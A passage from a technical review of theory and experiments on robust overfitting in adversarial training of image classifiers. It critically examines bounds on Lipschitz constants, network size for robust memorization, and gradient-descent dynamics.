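apart from logarithmic factors. Keeping $L$ constant therefore takes on the order of $nd$ parameters, whereas about $n$ can be enough to fit the labels without regard to smoothness. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 154 million.

The law assumes isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussians. With suitably scaled inputs, it means that any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ stays within about $L/\sqrt d$ of its average on almost all inputs. A fixed function that varies so little fits random label noise on all $n$ examples with probability of order $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ essentially different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, $p$ must be at least of order $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

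The law doesn't imply a robust generalization gap, because $L$ measures the network's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. A network can be very steep in a region with almost no data and still resist attacks on nearly all new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bubeck and Sellke themselves called the connection to robust generalization a "fantastic open problem".

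### An attempt to connect the law to the gap

More and colleagues study functions with outputs between $-1$ and $1$ and measure the squared difference between output and label. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. Their first lemma bounds the gap between robust test loss and robust training loss from below:

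$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \Big(\sqrt{\hat R_0(f)} + L\delta\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat R_0(f)$ is the clean training loss. The proof is short. An attack within δ moves the output by at most $L\delta$, which limits the robust training loss to the squared bracket. Robust test loss is at least clean test loss, which is at least $\sigma^2$.

Setting the radius to zero shows that this lower bound has nothing to do with attacks. The lemma then reduces to the fact that a function which fits its training labels more closely than the noise allows must do worse on new data. Suppose the labels are $+1$ and $-1$ and 10% of them are flipped at random, so that $\sigma^2 = 0.36$. For a function that fits every training label exactly, the lemma guarantees these gaps:

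| $L\delta$ | Guaranteed gap in squared loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 or more | none |

The guaranteed gap is largest with no attack and shrinks as the attack gets stronger. Without label noise, it is never positive. With no attack, the gap is in clean loss, so the lemma does not explain why clean accuracy is good while robust accuracy is poor.

More and colleagues then use the lemma to bound $L$. A gap requires a certain Rademacher complexity, which a set of functions with a small Lipschitz constant doesn't have. For the class as a whole, they recover the result of Wu and colleagues (2023) that $L$ must grow at least like $n^{1/d}$ for any distribution on a bounded region. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.0035, so this growth is negligible for images.

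When they restrict the class to functions with small robust loss, their lower bound on $L$ depends on the radius. For a fixed positive radius and a perfect fit, the bound levels off at $\sigma/\delta$ as $n$ grows. They interpret this as a change in the order of the Lipschitz constant that is visible only at the local scale.

However, the change appears to come from the proof. A function with small robust loss also has small clean loss, so their result applies to the same function with the radius set to zero. This gives a larger lower bound that keeps growing like $n^{1/d}$. The radius weakens the bound only because the lemma no longer guarantees a gap once $L\delta$ exceeds $\sigma$. The problem that Bubeck and Sellke posed therefore remains largely open.

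### Gradients of the loss around the data

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space is a crude measure, because attacks only matter near actual inputs. Li and Li (2023), in *Why Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting Both Happen in Adversarial Training*, an earlier version of the paper that defined the CGRO classifier, use the steepness of the loss near the data instead. Define

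$$S(f) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\xi\|\le\delta}\big\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x+\xi),y)\big\|_*\Big],$$

the largest gradient of the loss within reach of an attack, averaged over the distribution. The norm marked with a star measures how fast the loss can rise per unit of attack. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. Li and Li call $S(f)$ global flatness, although a large value means that the loss is steep.

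For a data distribution with a smooth density, they state that with high probability

$$\text{robust test loss} \;\le\; \text{robust training loss} + n^{-\frac{1}{d+2}}\; O\big(S(f)\big).$$

The factor in front hardly depends on the amount of data. For CIFAR-10 it is $50{,}000^{-1/3074}$, or 0.9965. Ten times as many images would reduce it to 0.9957, and halving it would require $2^{3074}$ times as many. In practice the bound is therefore a constant times the steepness of the loss.

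The proof splits the gap into two parts. The difference between robust and clean test loss is at most δ times $S(f)$, because the loss can't rise faster than its largest gradient. For the difference between clean test loss and robust training loss, Li and Li spread each training example over its δ-ball and compare the result with the true density of the data. This comparison has an error of order

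$$\delta^2 + n^{-1/2}\,\delta^{-d/2}.$$

The stated factor follows if the radius δ is about $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, since both parts of the gap are then of that order or smaller. The argument doesn't seem to give this factor for a radius fixed in advance. For CIFAR-10, the required radius would be 0.9965, almost the full range of a pixel. At the benchmark radius of 8/255, the second error term exceeds $10^{2300}$. The theorem thus suggests that steepness is worth measuring, but its proof does not cover the experiments the theorem is meant to explain.

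Li and Li pair this upper bound with a lower bound:

$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{clean test loss} \;\ge\; c\,\delta\;\mathbb E\big[\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\|_*\big]$$

for some constant $c > 0$. They describe it as a lower bound on the robust generalization gap, but it concerns the clean–robust gap, since both losses are on new data. For a small enough radius, it follows from moving each input in its steepest direction. At a fixed radius it needs a further condition, because a loss that rises sharply at first might level off after a tenth of the distance. An attack would then raise it by much less than δ times the initial gradient. They print no proof that would supply such a condition.

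Even so, the two inequalities suggest how a network could have low robust training error but high robust test error. Adversarial training reduces the gradients around the training images because attacks are computed only there. The training objective does not directly flatten the loss around other images.

Li and Li tested this with small networks, a LeNet on MNIST at radius 0.1 for 20 epochs and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 for 15 epochs. They searched balls of various radii around the training images for the largest gradient and the largest increase in loss. On both datasets the loss was flat within the radius used in training and very sharp just beyond it. If the networks had learned a generally smooth rule, there would be no reason to expect a change at exactly that distance, so the pattern fits robust memorization.

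They also tracked the gradients during training. Within the training radius, the gradients fell around training images on both datasets but rose around CIFAR-10 test images. The average gradient over the distribution, estimated on test images, grew much faster than the average over the training images, and the robust generalization gap grew along with it.

Of the results in this section, these measurements come closest to the behaviour to be explained, because they show the same network becoming flatter around its training images and steeper around new ones. The measurements come from short runs of small networks, and Li and Li present them only as curves. The gap and the steepness both increase with training time, so this correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

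## Network size: memorizing perturbed examples is cheap, robustness can be expensive

A network can be flat around its training images and steep around new ones only if it has enough parameters to treat each training image individually. Ordinary networks have enough for a dataset like CIFAR-10. A classifier that is robust on the whole distribution can need far more parameters, in the worst case exponentially many in the input dimension $d$.

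### Memorizing every training ball

Li and colleagues construct a network of ReLU units that robustly memorizes a training set with two classes, giving the correct label throughout the δ-ball around every example. Suppose the classes lie $2\rho$ apart. For each training example $x_i$ of class $+1$, one part of the network approximates the bump

$$\psi_i(x)=\frac{1}{1+C\,\|x-x_i\|^{2m}}.$$

With a suitable power $m$ and constant $C$, the bump exceeds 3/4 within δ of $x_i$ and stays below $1/(2n)$ in the ball around any example of class $-1$. The network's output is

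$$4\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\psi_i(x)-\tfrac52.$$

In the ball around a positive example, that example's own bump contributes at least 3, so the output is above 1/2. In the ball around a negative example, all the bumps add up to less than 1/2, so the output is below $-1/2$.

Each bump depends on the squared distance from $x$ to $x_i$, which is a sum of $d$ squares. A ReLU network can approximate a square very accurately with few parameters, so one bump takes about $d$ parameters. The whole network therefore has on the order of $nd$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and $nd$ is 154 million for CIFAR-10. The theorem also assumes that the classes are more than $4\delta$ apart, so that the bumps have room to fall off. The closest training images of different classes are almost $7\delta$ apart in CIFAR-10 but only $3\delta$ apart in SVHN.

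Li and colleagues also prove that some datasets require at least order $\sqrt{nd}$ parameters. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, work out when this bound applies. Their argument shows how two training examples can force a network to handle $d$ separate points:

1. Take the $d$ points that lie at distance 1 from the origin along the coordinate axes, and label each of them $+1$ or $-1$ in any way. Let $s$ be the vector of these labels.
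2. Place a training example of class $+1$ at $s$ and one of class $-1$ at $-s$. They are $2\sqrt d$ apart.
3. Each of the $d$ points is at distance $\sqrt{d-1}$ from the training example that has its label. If δ is slightly larger than this, a network that robustly memorizes the two examples also labels all $d$ points correctly.

Networks that can robustly memorize every such pair therefore shatter $d$ points. With $n/2$ pairs placed far apart, they shatter $nd/2$ points. The VC dimension of networks with $p$ parameters is at most of order $p^2$, up to logarithmic factors, so $p$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd}$, up to the same kind of factors.

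In this example, the balls of opposite classes almost touch. The ratio $r=\delta/\rho$, which would be 1 if they touched, must be at least $\sqrt{1-1/d}$, or 0.9998 for CIFAR-10's dimension. For smaller ratios, Kim and colleagues get a bound of order $\sqrt{n/(1-r^2)}$. At $r=0.3$, the measured value for CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this expression is only 5% larger than $\sqrt n$.

### The cost grows with the radius

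A different argument gives a stronger bound at moderate ratios. Suppose the training set has one example of class $-1$ at the origin and one of class $+1$ at each of the $d$ standard basis vectors, so that $\rho = 1/2$. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix with $m$ rows, one per unit. If two inputs differ by a vector that this matrix maps to zero, the network's output is the same for both.

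An attacker can move the origin and an axis point towards each other by δ each, which changes the difference between them by up to $2\delta = r$. Every axis point must therefore be at least $r$ away from the subspace that the matrix sends to zero. But the squared distances of the $d$ axis points from that subspace add up to at most $m$, so the smallest is at most $m/d$. It follows that

$$m \ge r^2 d.$$

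At $r=0.3$ and $d=3{,}072$, the first layer needs 277 units. If it is fully connected, it has at least 850,000 weights, compared with 12,400 for $\sqrt{nd}$.

Ordinary memorization, which has to fit only the examples themselves, is much cheaper. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) gives a network 12 units wide that fits any labels on $n$ points with about $\sqrt n$ parameters, plus $d$ for the inputs. This is possible because one weight of high precision can store the labels of many examples. Kim and colleagues show how the sufficient number of parameters rises from there:

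| Ratio $r=\delta/\rho$ | The same range for CIFAR-10's $n$ and $d$ | Sufficient parameters, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| up to $1/(5n\sqrt d)$ | up to 0.00000007 | $\sqrt n$ |
| from there to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | up to 0.0036 | $n\,d^{1/4}r^{1/2}$ |
| from there to 1 | up to 1 | $n\,d^2r^4$ |

In the middle range, the network may mislabel an arbitrarily small part of each ball. All three constructions start by projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions. Projecting from $d$ to $m$ dimensions shrinks the distances between examples by a factor of about $\sqrt{m/d}$ but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. Very small balls remain disjoint even in a few dimensions, but larger ones would overlap unless the network keeps on the order of $r^2d$ dimensions.

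Robustness therefore requires extra parameters unless the radius is far below any that experimenters use. At $r=0.3$, the last formula gives about 4 billion parameters for CIFAR-10, many more than the 154 million of Li and colleagues. Part of the difference arises because Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros, while Li and colleagues count only nonzero connections.

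### An accurate classifier that memorizes

Robust memorization accounts for low robust training error but not for good clean accuracy. Li and Li get both by combining memorization with a clean classifier, $f_{\text{clean}}$. They make three assumptions:

- The inputs are bounded, with every coordinate between 0 and 1.
- The classes are more than $2\delta$ apart.
- A ReLU network whose size is polynomial in $d$ has zero clean error but is not robust. This network is $f_{\text{clean}}$.

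The combined classifier overrides $f_{\text{clean}}$ near the training examples:

$$f_S(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } \|x-x_i\|\le\delta \text{ for some training example } x_i,\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because the classes are separated, balls around training examples from different classes do not overlap, so the robust training error is zero. The clean test error is also zero, because $f_{\text{clean}}$ correctly labels any new input outside the balls, and an input inside a ball must belong to the same class as the training example at its centre.

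A one-dimensional example shows what the override does. Class $-1$ fills the interval from 0 to 0.4 and class $+1$ the interval from 0.6 to 1, with inputs spread evenly over both. Let $\delta = 0.08$. The clean classifier has its boundary at 0.41, which is accurate but needlessly close to class $-1$. The training examples are 0.12 and 0.36 from class $-1$, and 0.65 and 0.85 from class $+1$.

| Interval | Label from $f_{\text{clean}}$ | Label from $f_S$ |
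|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.41 | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| 0.41 to 0.44 | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| 0.44 to 1 | $+1$ | $+1$ |

Before the override, an attacker could push the example at 0.36 across the boundary. The override moves the boundary to 0.44, the edge of that example's ball. New inputs between 0.36 and 0.40 remain vulnerable, so the robust test error is 5%, down from 8.75% for $f_{\text{clean}}$.

So the override also helped some new inputs, and with more data it would help nearly all of them. With 50 training examples in class $-1$, the largest of them would typically lie within 0.01 of the class's edge, and the robust test error would fall to about 1%. The three assumptions therefore don't guarantee high robust test error. If a distribution had only ten possible inputs, a modest training set would contain them all, and $f_S$ would be perfectly robust.

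The missing condition is that most attacks on new inputs fall outside the training balls. An attack on a new input $x$ still works if $f_{\text{clean}}$ mislabels some point within $\delta$ of $x$ that lies outside every training ball. This is guaranteed if $f_{\text{clean}}$ is vulnerable at $x$ and no training example lies within $2\delta$ of $x$.

CIFAR-10 appears to meet this condition. When Yang and colleagues gave its images random labels, the closest test and training images with different labels were 0.098 apart, more than $2\delta$, which is 0.063. The measurement covers nine out of ten pairs, because random labels differ that often. If even two test images had a training image within $2\delta$, the chance that the measurement would miss both is only about 1%. In 3,072 dimensions, overriding the labels around the training images therefore has practically no effect on attacks against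 new images.

Adversarially trained networks have higher robust test accuracy than this construction. Suppose $f_{\text{clean}}$ were the undefended network that Zhang and colleagues tested, with 94.85% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. Then $f_S$ would have the same clean accuracy, 100% robust training accuracy and practically no robust test accuracy. Adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on about half of the test images, so they have also learned some robustness that carries over to new images.

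### Counting the parameters

To build $f_S$ as a network, Li and Li write it as a sum,

$$f_{\text{clean}}(x)+\sum_i\big(y_i-f_{\text{clean}}(x)\big)\,I_i(x),$$

where $I_i(x)$ is 1 within δ of $x_i$ and 0 elsewhere. ReLU networks are continuous, so a steep ramp has to replace the jump from 1 to 0. The ramp fits into the gap between balls of opposite classes, which exists because the classes are more than $2\delta$ apart. Each term needs a squared distance, a ramp made of two ReLU units and an approximate multiplication. The total is order $nd$ up to logarithms, plus the polynomial size of $f_{\text{clean}}$.

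The sum equals $f_S$ only where at most one ball covers $x$, but balls of the same class can overlap. If two balls of class $+1$ cover $x$ and $f_{\text{clean}}(x)=5$, the sum is $5-4-4=-3$, which has the wrong sign even though $f_{\text{clean}}$ and both balls give the right class. Clipping $f_{\text{clean}}$ to $[-1,1]$ fixes this and takes a few more units. With $k$ overlapping balls of class $+1$, the sum is $k-(k-1)f_{\text{clean}}(x)$, which is at least 1 because the clipped $f_{\text{clean}}(x)$ is at most 1.

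### Robustness can take exponential size

Li and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can need exponentially many parameters even when a linear rule separates the classes perfectly. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the proof runs as follows:

1. Place a grid of points on the plane where the last coordinate equals 1/2. With $K$ points along each of the other $d-1$ directions, the grid has $K^{d-1}$ points. Choose $K$ as the whole part of $1/(2\rho)$, which keeps neighbours at least $2\rho$ apart.
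2. Give each grid point a label, $+1$ or $-1$, in any way. Shift the points labelled $+1$ slightly up along the last coordinate and those labelled $-1$ slightly down, by no more than δ. The shifted points are the data.
3. Whatever the labels are, checking whether the last coordinate exceeds 1/2 classifies every point correctly.
4. An attacker can undo the shift and return each point to the plane. A robust classifier must therefore assign the right label to every grid point on the plane itself, where the last coordinate gives no information.
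5. If networks with $p$ parameters could do this for every labelling, they would shatter the grid, and their VC dimension would be at least $K^{d-1}$. But their VC dimension is at most polynomial in $p$, so $p$ has to be exponential in $d$.

Allowing some errors doesn't help much. If the networks may fail under attack on up to 10% of the points, a counting argument still gives a VC dimension of at least $K^{d-1}/20$, so they need at least on the order of $K^{(d-1)/6}$ parameters. With CIFAR-10's dimension and measured class separation, $K$ is 4 and this expression is about $10^{308}$. The same argument covers any model whose VC dimension is at most polynomial in the number of its parameters, so switching to another common activation function would not avoid the problem.

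Clean classification is easy in this example. Li and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a linear rule with clean error $\beta$ from about $d/\beta^2$ examples. Li and Li complete their argument with the same construction, a distribution that satisfies their three assumptions and on which every network of less than exponential size has robust test error above a positive constant. A network with only about $nd$ parameters plus a polynomial in $d$ can be accurate on clean inputs and memorize the training balls.

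If the two classes are separated but no simple rule classifies the clean data, Li and colleagues show that even clean classification needs a network of exponential size in the worst case. Separation alone therefore doesn't create the gap in network size between clean and robust classification. Exponential size is also enough for robustness, since a network with about $((1-r)\rho)^{-d}$ parameters can approximate the Lipschitz classifier built from distances to the two classes.

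### How much the worst case explains

The lower bound holds for the hardest labelling of the grid, but other separated distributions can be easy to classify robustly. For example, if an empty slab thicker than $2\delta$ lies between two classes, a linear rule with $d+1$ parameters is perfectly robust in any dimension. The theorem doesn't establish whether images are more like the hard case or the easy one.

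The hard example is also impossible to learn from a realistic number of examples, whatever the size of the network. Suppose the labels come from coin tosses and the inputs are spread evenly over the grid. Once the attacker has returned a new input to the plane, its label is independent of everything in the training set unless the same grid point appeared there. The expected robust error of any learner is therefore at least

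$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{n}{K^{d-1}}\right).$$

With 50,000 examples and $4^{3071}$ grid points, this is practically one half. An exponentially large network could represent the robust classifier, but training could not find it. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that networks fail only because they are too small. It is closer to the *No Free Robustness* theorem, where robust accuracy is unattainable because the training set lacks the necessary information.

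The proof depends on labels that can change arbitrarily between neighbouring grid points, but real labels may be more regular. *Is robust overfitting inevitable?* uses approximation theory to study whether networks that overfit in adversarial training can still generalize.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Li and colleagues cite a study that compressed MNIST digits from 784 pixels to about ten numbers. They model such data as lying on a manifold, a smooth $k$-dimensional surface inside the $d$-dimensional space, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$.

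Under technical conditions on the surface, they prove that a network can have zero robust test error with about

$$\left(\frac{(1-r)\rho}{\sqrt d}\right)^{-\tilde k}$$

parameters, where $\tilde k$ is of order $k\log d$. The proof covers the surface with small patches, projects each patch onto about $\tilde k$ dimensions and approximates the Lipschitz robust classifier there. The exponent now depends mainly on $k$. But $d$ still enters through both the base and the exponent, so for fixed $k$ the bound grows faster than any power of $d$.

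The theorem covers only attackers who stay on the surface. An attacker who changes each pixel separately will usually leave it, and the construction does not control the network's output off the surface.

In the other direction, Li and colleagues show that some classes on the surface require at least order

$$\left(2\rho\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

parameters for low robust error. This is exponential in $k$ if the expression in brackets is below 1. For MNIST, with $k=10$ and a measured class separation of 0.737, it is 6.5, so the bound is far below a single parameter. The separation would have to be less than 0.11 for the bound to be informative at that dimension.

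The proof of this lower bound uses many well-separated points on the surface with arbitrary labels. Unlike in the grid example, no simple rule classifies the clean points, so clean classification is as hard as robust classification. The bound shows that some cases remain hard even in low dimension, but it can't explain why networks succeed on clean images and fail under attack.

### Experiments with larger networks

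All these theorems are about which functions a network can represent. Even when a small network that memorizes the perturbed examples exists, training may not find it. Experiments can at least test whether network size limits robust fitting in practice.

Li and Li trained Wide ResNets with 34 layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with PGD at the usual radius of 8/255, and varied only their width:

| Width factor | Robust training accuracy |
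|---|---|
| 1 | 64.19% |
| 2 | 79.82% |
| 5 | 97.37% |
| 10 | 99.57% |

Narrow networks cannot fit the perturbed training images, or at least do not under this procedure, while wide ones fit them almost completely.

Li and Li enlarged LeNet, a small convolutional network, by multiplying the numbers of filters and hidden units, and trained it adversarially on MNIST with a radius of 0.3. Up to a factor of 8, the trained network predicted the same digit for every image, and its robust training accuracy was 11.70%. At a factor of 12, robust training accuracy jumped to 99.3%. The small networks could learn accurate clean classifiers through ordinary training, so robust fitting required a larger network than clean fitting.

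Li and Li regard these results as matching their theorems, but the match is loose. At factor 12, the MNIST network has 12 filters in its first layer, 24 in its second and 384 hidden units, so it has roughly half a million weights at most. For MNIST's 60,000 training images, $nd$ is 47 million. The network is therefore far too small to store a separate bump for each training image and must fit them in a way that needs fewer weights. Li and Li also report that the robust generalization gap stays large at first as networks grow and then gradually narrows. Their theorems don't predict the narrowing or the network size at which it begins.

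### Memorizing random labels

Random labels give a cleaner test of memorization because a network can't learn anything from them that applies to new images. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2022) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and width factor 10 against the usual 10-step PGD attack.

With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on these labels. It has about 36 million parameters, so robustly memorizing CIFAR-10 takes far fewer parameters than the $nd$ estimate of 154 million. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout did not significantly affect the network's ability to memorize the labels robustly.

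Plain PGD training failed to converge on the same labels, although both it and TRADES reach almost 100% accuracy on the true ones. Changing the architecture, the optimizer, the number of attack steps or the radius didn't help. The network had enough capacity, because TRADES had fit these labels with it, so the obstacle was the training method.

Dong and colleagues trace the failure to unstable gradients. Near the initial weights, a small change in the weights altered the gradient of the plain PGD loss much more than that of the TRADES loss. Plain PGD training works on the perturbed images from the start. TRADES minimizes the loss on the original images plus a penalty for changes in the prediction under attack. In the first 25 epochs, the TRADES network began to memorize the original images while its robust accuracy stayed flat, and it fitted the perturbed images only afterwards.

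They then confirmed this explanation by starting with the loss on the original images and gradually shifting the weight to the loss on the attacked ones. With this schedule, PGD training also memorized the random labels. Whether training reaches the memorizing solution can thus depend on the method, even when the network and data are the same.

Dong and colleagues also used the networks trained on random labels to test measures of complexity. A useful measure should be higher for these networks, which generalize worst. But the product of the layers' spectral norms, which appears in several robust generalization bounds, was sometimes lower for them than for networks trained on true labels. The sum of absolute weights and the curvature of the loss around the inputs were unreliable in the same way. The flatness of the loss with respect to the weights was more reliable.

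### Hard examples and robust overfitting

A network that can memorize random labels may behave differently when trained on true ones. Dong and colleagues propose that with true labels, memorization matters late in training, when the network fits its hardest examples. Some images lie close to another class, so a confident label may be wrong for their worst-case perturbed copies. Forcing the network to be confident on those copies would act like training on noisy labels.

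They support this with two observations. Robust overfitting disappeared at small perturbation radii, where the original label is more likely to be correct for every perturbed copy. Two separately trained networks also largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come from the images.

To discourage confident fitting of these examples, Dong and colleagues added a penalty that keeps each prediction close to a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was as follows:

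| Training method | Most robust checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| PGD with the penalty | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| TRADES | 49.03% | 46.80% |
| TRADES with the penalty | 49.77% | 49.20% |

The penalty removed most of the late decline, but methods designed for other reasons did about as well. Averaging the network's weights during training, combined with learning from another network's softer predictions, ended at 49.83%. The penalty's success is therefore only weak evidence that noisy labels cause robust overfitting. Even at its most robust checkpoint, the PGD network with the penalty had 82.35% clean accuracy, almost 32 points above its accuracy under AutoAttack, so most of the gap between clean and robust accuracy remained after the penalty prevented the late memorization of hard examples.

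## What gradient descent learns: part of the signal, then the noise

A network can be constructed that memorizes its perturbed training set and still classifies clean images well, but this doesn't show that training produces such a network. Li and Li therefore also follow gradient descent step by step on artificial data. In this setting, adversarial training first learns just enough of the real pattern to classify clean inputs, then fits the perturbed training examples by memorizing their noise.

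### One informative patch among noise

An input consists of $P$ patches, each a list of $b$ numbers, so $d = Pb$. One patch carries the label $y = \pm1$ and equals

$$s\,y\,w^*,$$

where $w^*$ is a fixed direction of length 1 and $s$ is the signal strength. All other patches are Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction perpendicular to $w^*$, and each has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt b$. Li and Li compare the signal patch to a cat's whiskers and the noise patches to the background of the photo. They assume that $s$ grows faster than $\sigma\sqrt b$, because with a much weaker signal even clean generalization fails.

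The learner is a two-layer convolutional network. It applies each of its $m$ filters $w_r$ to every patch and adds up the cubes of the responses. Apart from a constant factor,

$$f(x) = \sum_{r=1}^m\sum_{j=1}^P \big(w_r\cdot x[j]\big)^3 .$$

The cube makes strong responses count for much more than weak ones. Li and Li chose a nonlinear network because adversarially trained linear models can generalize robustly in similar settings, and so don't reproduce the pattern.

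The training loss is a weighted average of the logistic loss on clean examples, with weight $1-\lambda$, and on attacked examples, with weight $\lambda$. The theorem requires $\lambda < 1$, so it does not cover the plain min-max objective, which uses only attacked examples.

Li and Li also restrict the attack. During training, the attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along $w^*$. The radius is

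$$\delta = s\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt b\;\mathrm{polylog}(b)}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{polylog}(b)$ is a power of $\log b$. The attacker subtracts δ from the signal and leaves $s-\delta$, a small fraction that shrinks as patches get longer. A network that had learned only $w^*$ would still classify every attacked input correctly, since the noise has no component in that direction. If training fails to generalize robustly against this attack, the data don't make failure unavoidable.

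### Signal learned and noise memorized

Two quantities describe what the filters have learned:

$$U=\sum_r (w_r\cdot w^*)^3,\qquad V_i=\sum_r\sum_{j\text{ noise}}\big(y_i\,w_r\cdot x_i[j]\big)^3 .$$

$U$ measures the signal learned, which is useful for every input. $V_i$ measures how far the network has memorized the noise of training example $i$. The score in favour of the correct label is

$$s^3U+V_i \ \text{ without an attack},\qquad (s-\delta)^3U+V_i \ \text{ with one}.$$

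The network can make the attacked score positive with a very large $U$ or with a moderate $V_i$.

How fast a filter learns the signal depends on how badly the network still fits the examples. The logistic loss gives an example with score $z$ the weight $g(z) = 1/(1+e^z)$, which is one half at $z=0$ and close to zero for a well-fitted example. With learning rate $\eta$, one step increases the filter's signal response $u_r = w_r\cdot w^*$ by

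$$3\eta\,u_r^2\;\frac1n\sum_i\Big[(1-\lambda)\,s^3 g(\text{clean score}_i)+\lambda\,(s-\delta)^3 g(\text{attacked score}_i)\Big].$$

If $b = 100$ and we ignore the logarithmic factor, $s-\delta$ is $s/10$ and its cube is $s^3/1000$. Even with $\lambda = 0.9$, attacked examples initially contribute less than 1% as much to signal learning as clean ones, so the network learns the signal almost entirely from the clean part of the loss.

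### Three phases of training

In the first phase, the signal grows. Let $u$ be the largest signal response of any filter. Li and Li prove that

$$u_{t+1}\ \ge\ u_t+c\,\eta s^3\,u_t^2\;g\big(s^3U_t\big)$$

for a constant $c>0$. Since the increase is proportional to $u^2$, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, and the filter that happened to start closest to $w^*$ pulls ahead. If the initial weights have size $\sigma_0$, then after about $1/(\eta s^3\sigma_0)$ steps $u$ is of order $1/s$. At that point $s^3U$ is of order 1, and the network classifies clean examples correctly.

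Growth then stalls. The clean examples have high scores, so their weights $g$ are small. The attacked examples still have large weights, but the factor $(s-\delta)^3$ nearly cancels their effect on the signal. If $T_0$ is the end of the first phase, then

$$u_t\ \le\ \tilde O\!\left(\frac1s\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\eta(s-\delta)^3}{n}\right)\sum_{t'=T_0}^{t-1}\sum_i g\big((s-\delta)^3U_{t'}+V_{i,t'}\big),$$

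where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The double sum stops growing quickly once the $V_i$ are large enough to fit the attacked examples.

In the third phase, the noise fits them. Let $v$ be the largest response of any filter to one noise patch of example $i$, multiplied by the label $y_i$. It satisfies

$$v_t\ \ge\ v_0+c\,\frac{\eta\sigma^2b}{n}\sum_{t'<t} g(V_{i,t'})\,v_{t'}^2-\tilde O\!\left(\frac{P\sigma^2\sqrt b}{s}\right).$$

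This growth is also quadratic, but slower. All $n$ examples push the filters towards the same signal, whereas mainly example $i$ pushes them towards its own noise, hence the factor $1/n$. Memorization takes about $n/(\eta\sigma_0\sigma^3b^{3/2})$ steps, which is

$$n\left(\frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt b}\right)^3$$

times as long as learning the signal. Afterwards every $V_i$ is of order 1, and the training loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

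### Fresh noise decides the label

The resulting theorem, number 5.9 in the paper, says that after a number of steps polynomial in $b$, with high probability, $U$ is of order $s^{-3}$ and every $V_i$ is of order 1. As a consequence,

$$R_{\text{clean}}=o(1),\qquad \hat R_{\text{rob}}=o(1),\qquad R_{\text{rob}}\ge\tfrac12-o(1).$$

The trained network is therefore a CGRO classifier, and gradient descent finds it without anyone building in a lookup table.

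A small example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose patches have length 100, there are 20 training examples with one noise patch each, and a single filter has response 1 to a clean signal patch and about 1 to each memorized noise patch. To produce the responses to noise, the filter's weights include the sum of the 20 noise patches, each multiplied by its label and divided by $\sigma^2b$. The filter's response to a new noise patch is then random, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$. Half the time, the response is below 0.3 in absolute value and its cube is below 0.03.

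| Input | Signal part of the score | Noise part of the score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example, clean | 1 | about 1 | near 0 |
| Training example, attacked | 0.001 | about 1 | below 1% |
| New example, clean | 1 | typically ±0.03 | 1.3% |
| New example, attacked | 0.001 | typically ±0.03 | 41% |

On a clean new input, the signal outweighs the noise. The attack reduces the signal part to 0.001, so the sign of the fresh noise usually determines the predicted label. Including the logarithmic factor omitted from this calculation would weaken the attacked signal further and bring the error closer to 50%.

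### An attack as strong as the signal

Li and Li simulated the model with patches of length 100, two patches per input, 20 training examples and 10 filters. After 100 steps, clean test accuracy was 98.5%, robust test accuracy was 17.5% and robust training accuracy was 100%. Signal learning rose first and levelled off, and noise memorization followed, as the theorem predicts.

But the simulation sets both $s$ and δ to 10, so an attack can erase the signal completely. Attacked inputs from the two classes then look the same, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust test accuracy. The low test accuracy is therefore poor evidence that memorization caused the failure. It is also well below the 50% that erasing the signal would produce. The evaluation used what Li and Li call the standard PGD attack, which probably changed the noise patches too.

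The theorem keeps δ slightly below $s$, but it depends on restricting the attacker to the signal patch. If an attacker under the $\ell_2$ norm could change every patch, it could take $0.7s$ from the signal and add $0.7s$ of the opposite signal to a noise patch. The total change has length $0.99s$, which is within δ when patches are long. Even a network that had learned only $w^*$ would fail, because the false signal contributes $0.7^3 = 0.343$, while what remains of the true signal contributes $0.3^3 = 0.027$.

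Such an attacker could also defeat the memorizing network on its own training examples. Reversing all the noise patches turns $V_i$ into $-V_i$, and this uses little of the budget because the patches are much shorter than $s$ in the limit. The proof shows that robust training error vanishes under the restricted attack only. The theorem's three statements are consistent with each other if "robust" refers to the restricted attack throughout.

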